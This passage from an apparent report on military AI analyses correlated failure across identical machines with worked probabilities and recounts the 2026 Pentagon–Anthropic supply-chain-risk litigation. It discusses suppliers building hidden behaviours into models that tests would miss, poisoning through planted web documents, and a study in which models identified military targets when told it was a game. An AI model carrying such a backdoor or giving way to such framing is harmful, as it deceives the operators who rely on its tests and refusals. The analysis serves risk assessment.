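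There is no confirmed public case of an enemy manipulating a fielded military AI into acting against its own side. Iran's claim about the RQ-170 drone comes closest, but it is unproven and concerned navigation signals. The lack of cases is weak evidence of safety, since an army would probably classify such a loss and the attacker would want to keep the method secret to use it again. But Iran announced its claimed success at once, and another government that turned an enemy's weapons against it might also want the publicity.

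### One flaw in 1,000 machines

Scharre's warning in 2016 was that identical weapons could all fail in the same way. Some invented numbers show why this matters even if the average loss stays the same. Suppose that an army has 1,000 machines, an enemy attacks them all at once, and the attack has a 0.2% chance of working on any given machine. The expected loss is

1,000 × 0.002 = 2 machines

An attack takes two machines on average, whether the machines respond independently or all respond alike. If they respond alike, 499 attacks in 500 will do nothing and one will take the entire fleet. The table assumes that each new attack differs from the last and that the army doesn't repair the flaw between attacks.

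| | Machines fail separately | Machines fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per attack | 2 | 2 |
| Chance that an attack takes no machines | 13.5% | 99.8% |
| Chance that an attack takes more than ten | Less than 1 in 100,000 | 0.2% |
| Chance of losing all 1,000 at once during 100 attacks | Practically zero | 18% |

An army whose machines fail independently will lose one or two in most attacks, and can study and correct what went wrong. But if the machines all fail together, its commanders may see dozens of attacks have no effect and conclude that the machines are safe.

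If an army's machines all respond alike, its testers learn no more from trying one attack on 100 of them than from trying it on one, so they need to try many different attacks. If only 1 in 500 attacks works, they would need to try about 1,500 to have a 95% chance of finding one that does.

An enemy who has captured a machine could run the same tests in private, and would need about 500 attempts on average.

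Real fleets would fall between the two columns. Machines with the same software see a scene from different angles, so a sign might mislead only some of them. An attack also has to reach every machine at once. A radio signal or a widely shared document might do that, but a sign on one roof can't.

### When the feared manipulator is the supplier

In 2026 the Pentagon treated Anthropic, one of its own suppliers, as a possible manipulator. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but the two sides then disagreed over terms. Metz's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* explains that the company wanted assurances that nobody would use its AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government rejected any restrictions.

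On 27 February and 3 March 2026, President Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. They told federal agencies to permanently stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing business with it, even business unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

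The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to a summary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, "Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld" (November 2026). The argument has some merit. Because a supplier trains the model, it could build in a behaviour that the customer's tests would miss, without relying on 250 documents planted on the web. Developers also openly train their models to rank the developer's rules above a customer's instructions, and a commander might reasonably object to a system in which a company makes the final decision.

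In its request for a rehearing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic objects that the government may now exclude a contractor "absent any evidence of hostility or bad motive". It also argues that Hegseth skipped the legally required notice and chance to respond. Asking for restrictions during negotiations is quite different from secretly sabotaging a product. But a company that strongly objects to how a customer uses its product does have a motive to interfere, and the customer can't easily rule out interference by inspecting the model's weights.

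The same reasoning would apply to every company that trains a model for the military, so excluding one of them does little to solve the general problem. The Pentagon could reduce the risk by keeping its own fixed copy of a model, testing each update and deciding when to install it. That would prevent a supplier from changing the model during a war, but the supplier could still hide something in it before delivery.

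Restrictions that are openly trained into a model may also be weaker than either side would like. Terrill's *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds* (2026) reports that about half of the commercial models tested by researchers at Vals AI would identify military targets immediately, and almost all would if told it was for a game. A supplier that wants to limit how an army uses its model would therefore be unwise to rely on the model's refusals alone, which helps explain why it might also ask for a contract.

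The dispute went to two courts because the government had used two laws. According to Anthropic's appeal brief (2026), one designation rests on a military procurement statute and the other on a separate procurement statute. The company challenged the first designation in San Francisco and the second in the federal appeals court in Washington. The San Francisco court temporarily blocked the first designation in March. In August it ruled for Anthropic, calling the government's supporting record "slim" and, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, finding that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

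From the start, the Washington court was more willing to defer to the Pentagon. In an earlier ruling, quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, it had weighed financial harm to "a single private company" against judges managing the military's AI supply during a war. On 25 September it upheld the second designation 2–1. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, found that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to conclude that continuing to use Claude was a national security risk. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At a hearing in May, she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*).

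The two rulings can both stand because they concern different statutes, but they differ widely on how much evidence the government needs before treating a supplier as a threat. On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, wrote on 20 November that they probably would, because the full court had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling stands in the meantime.
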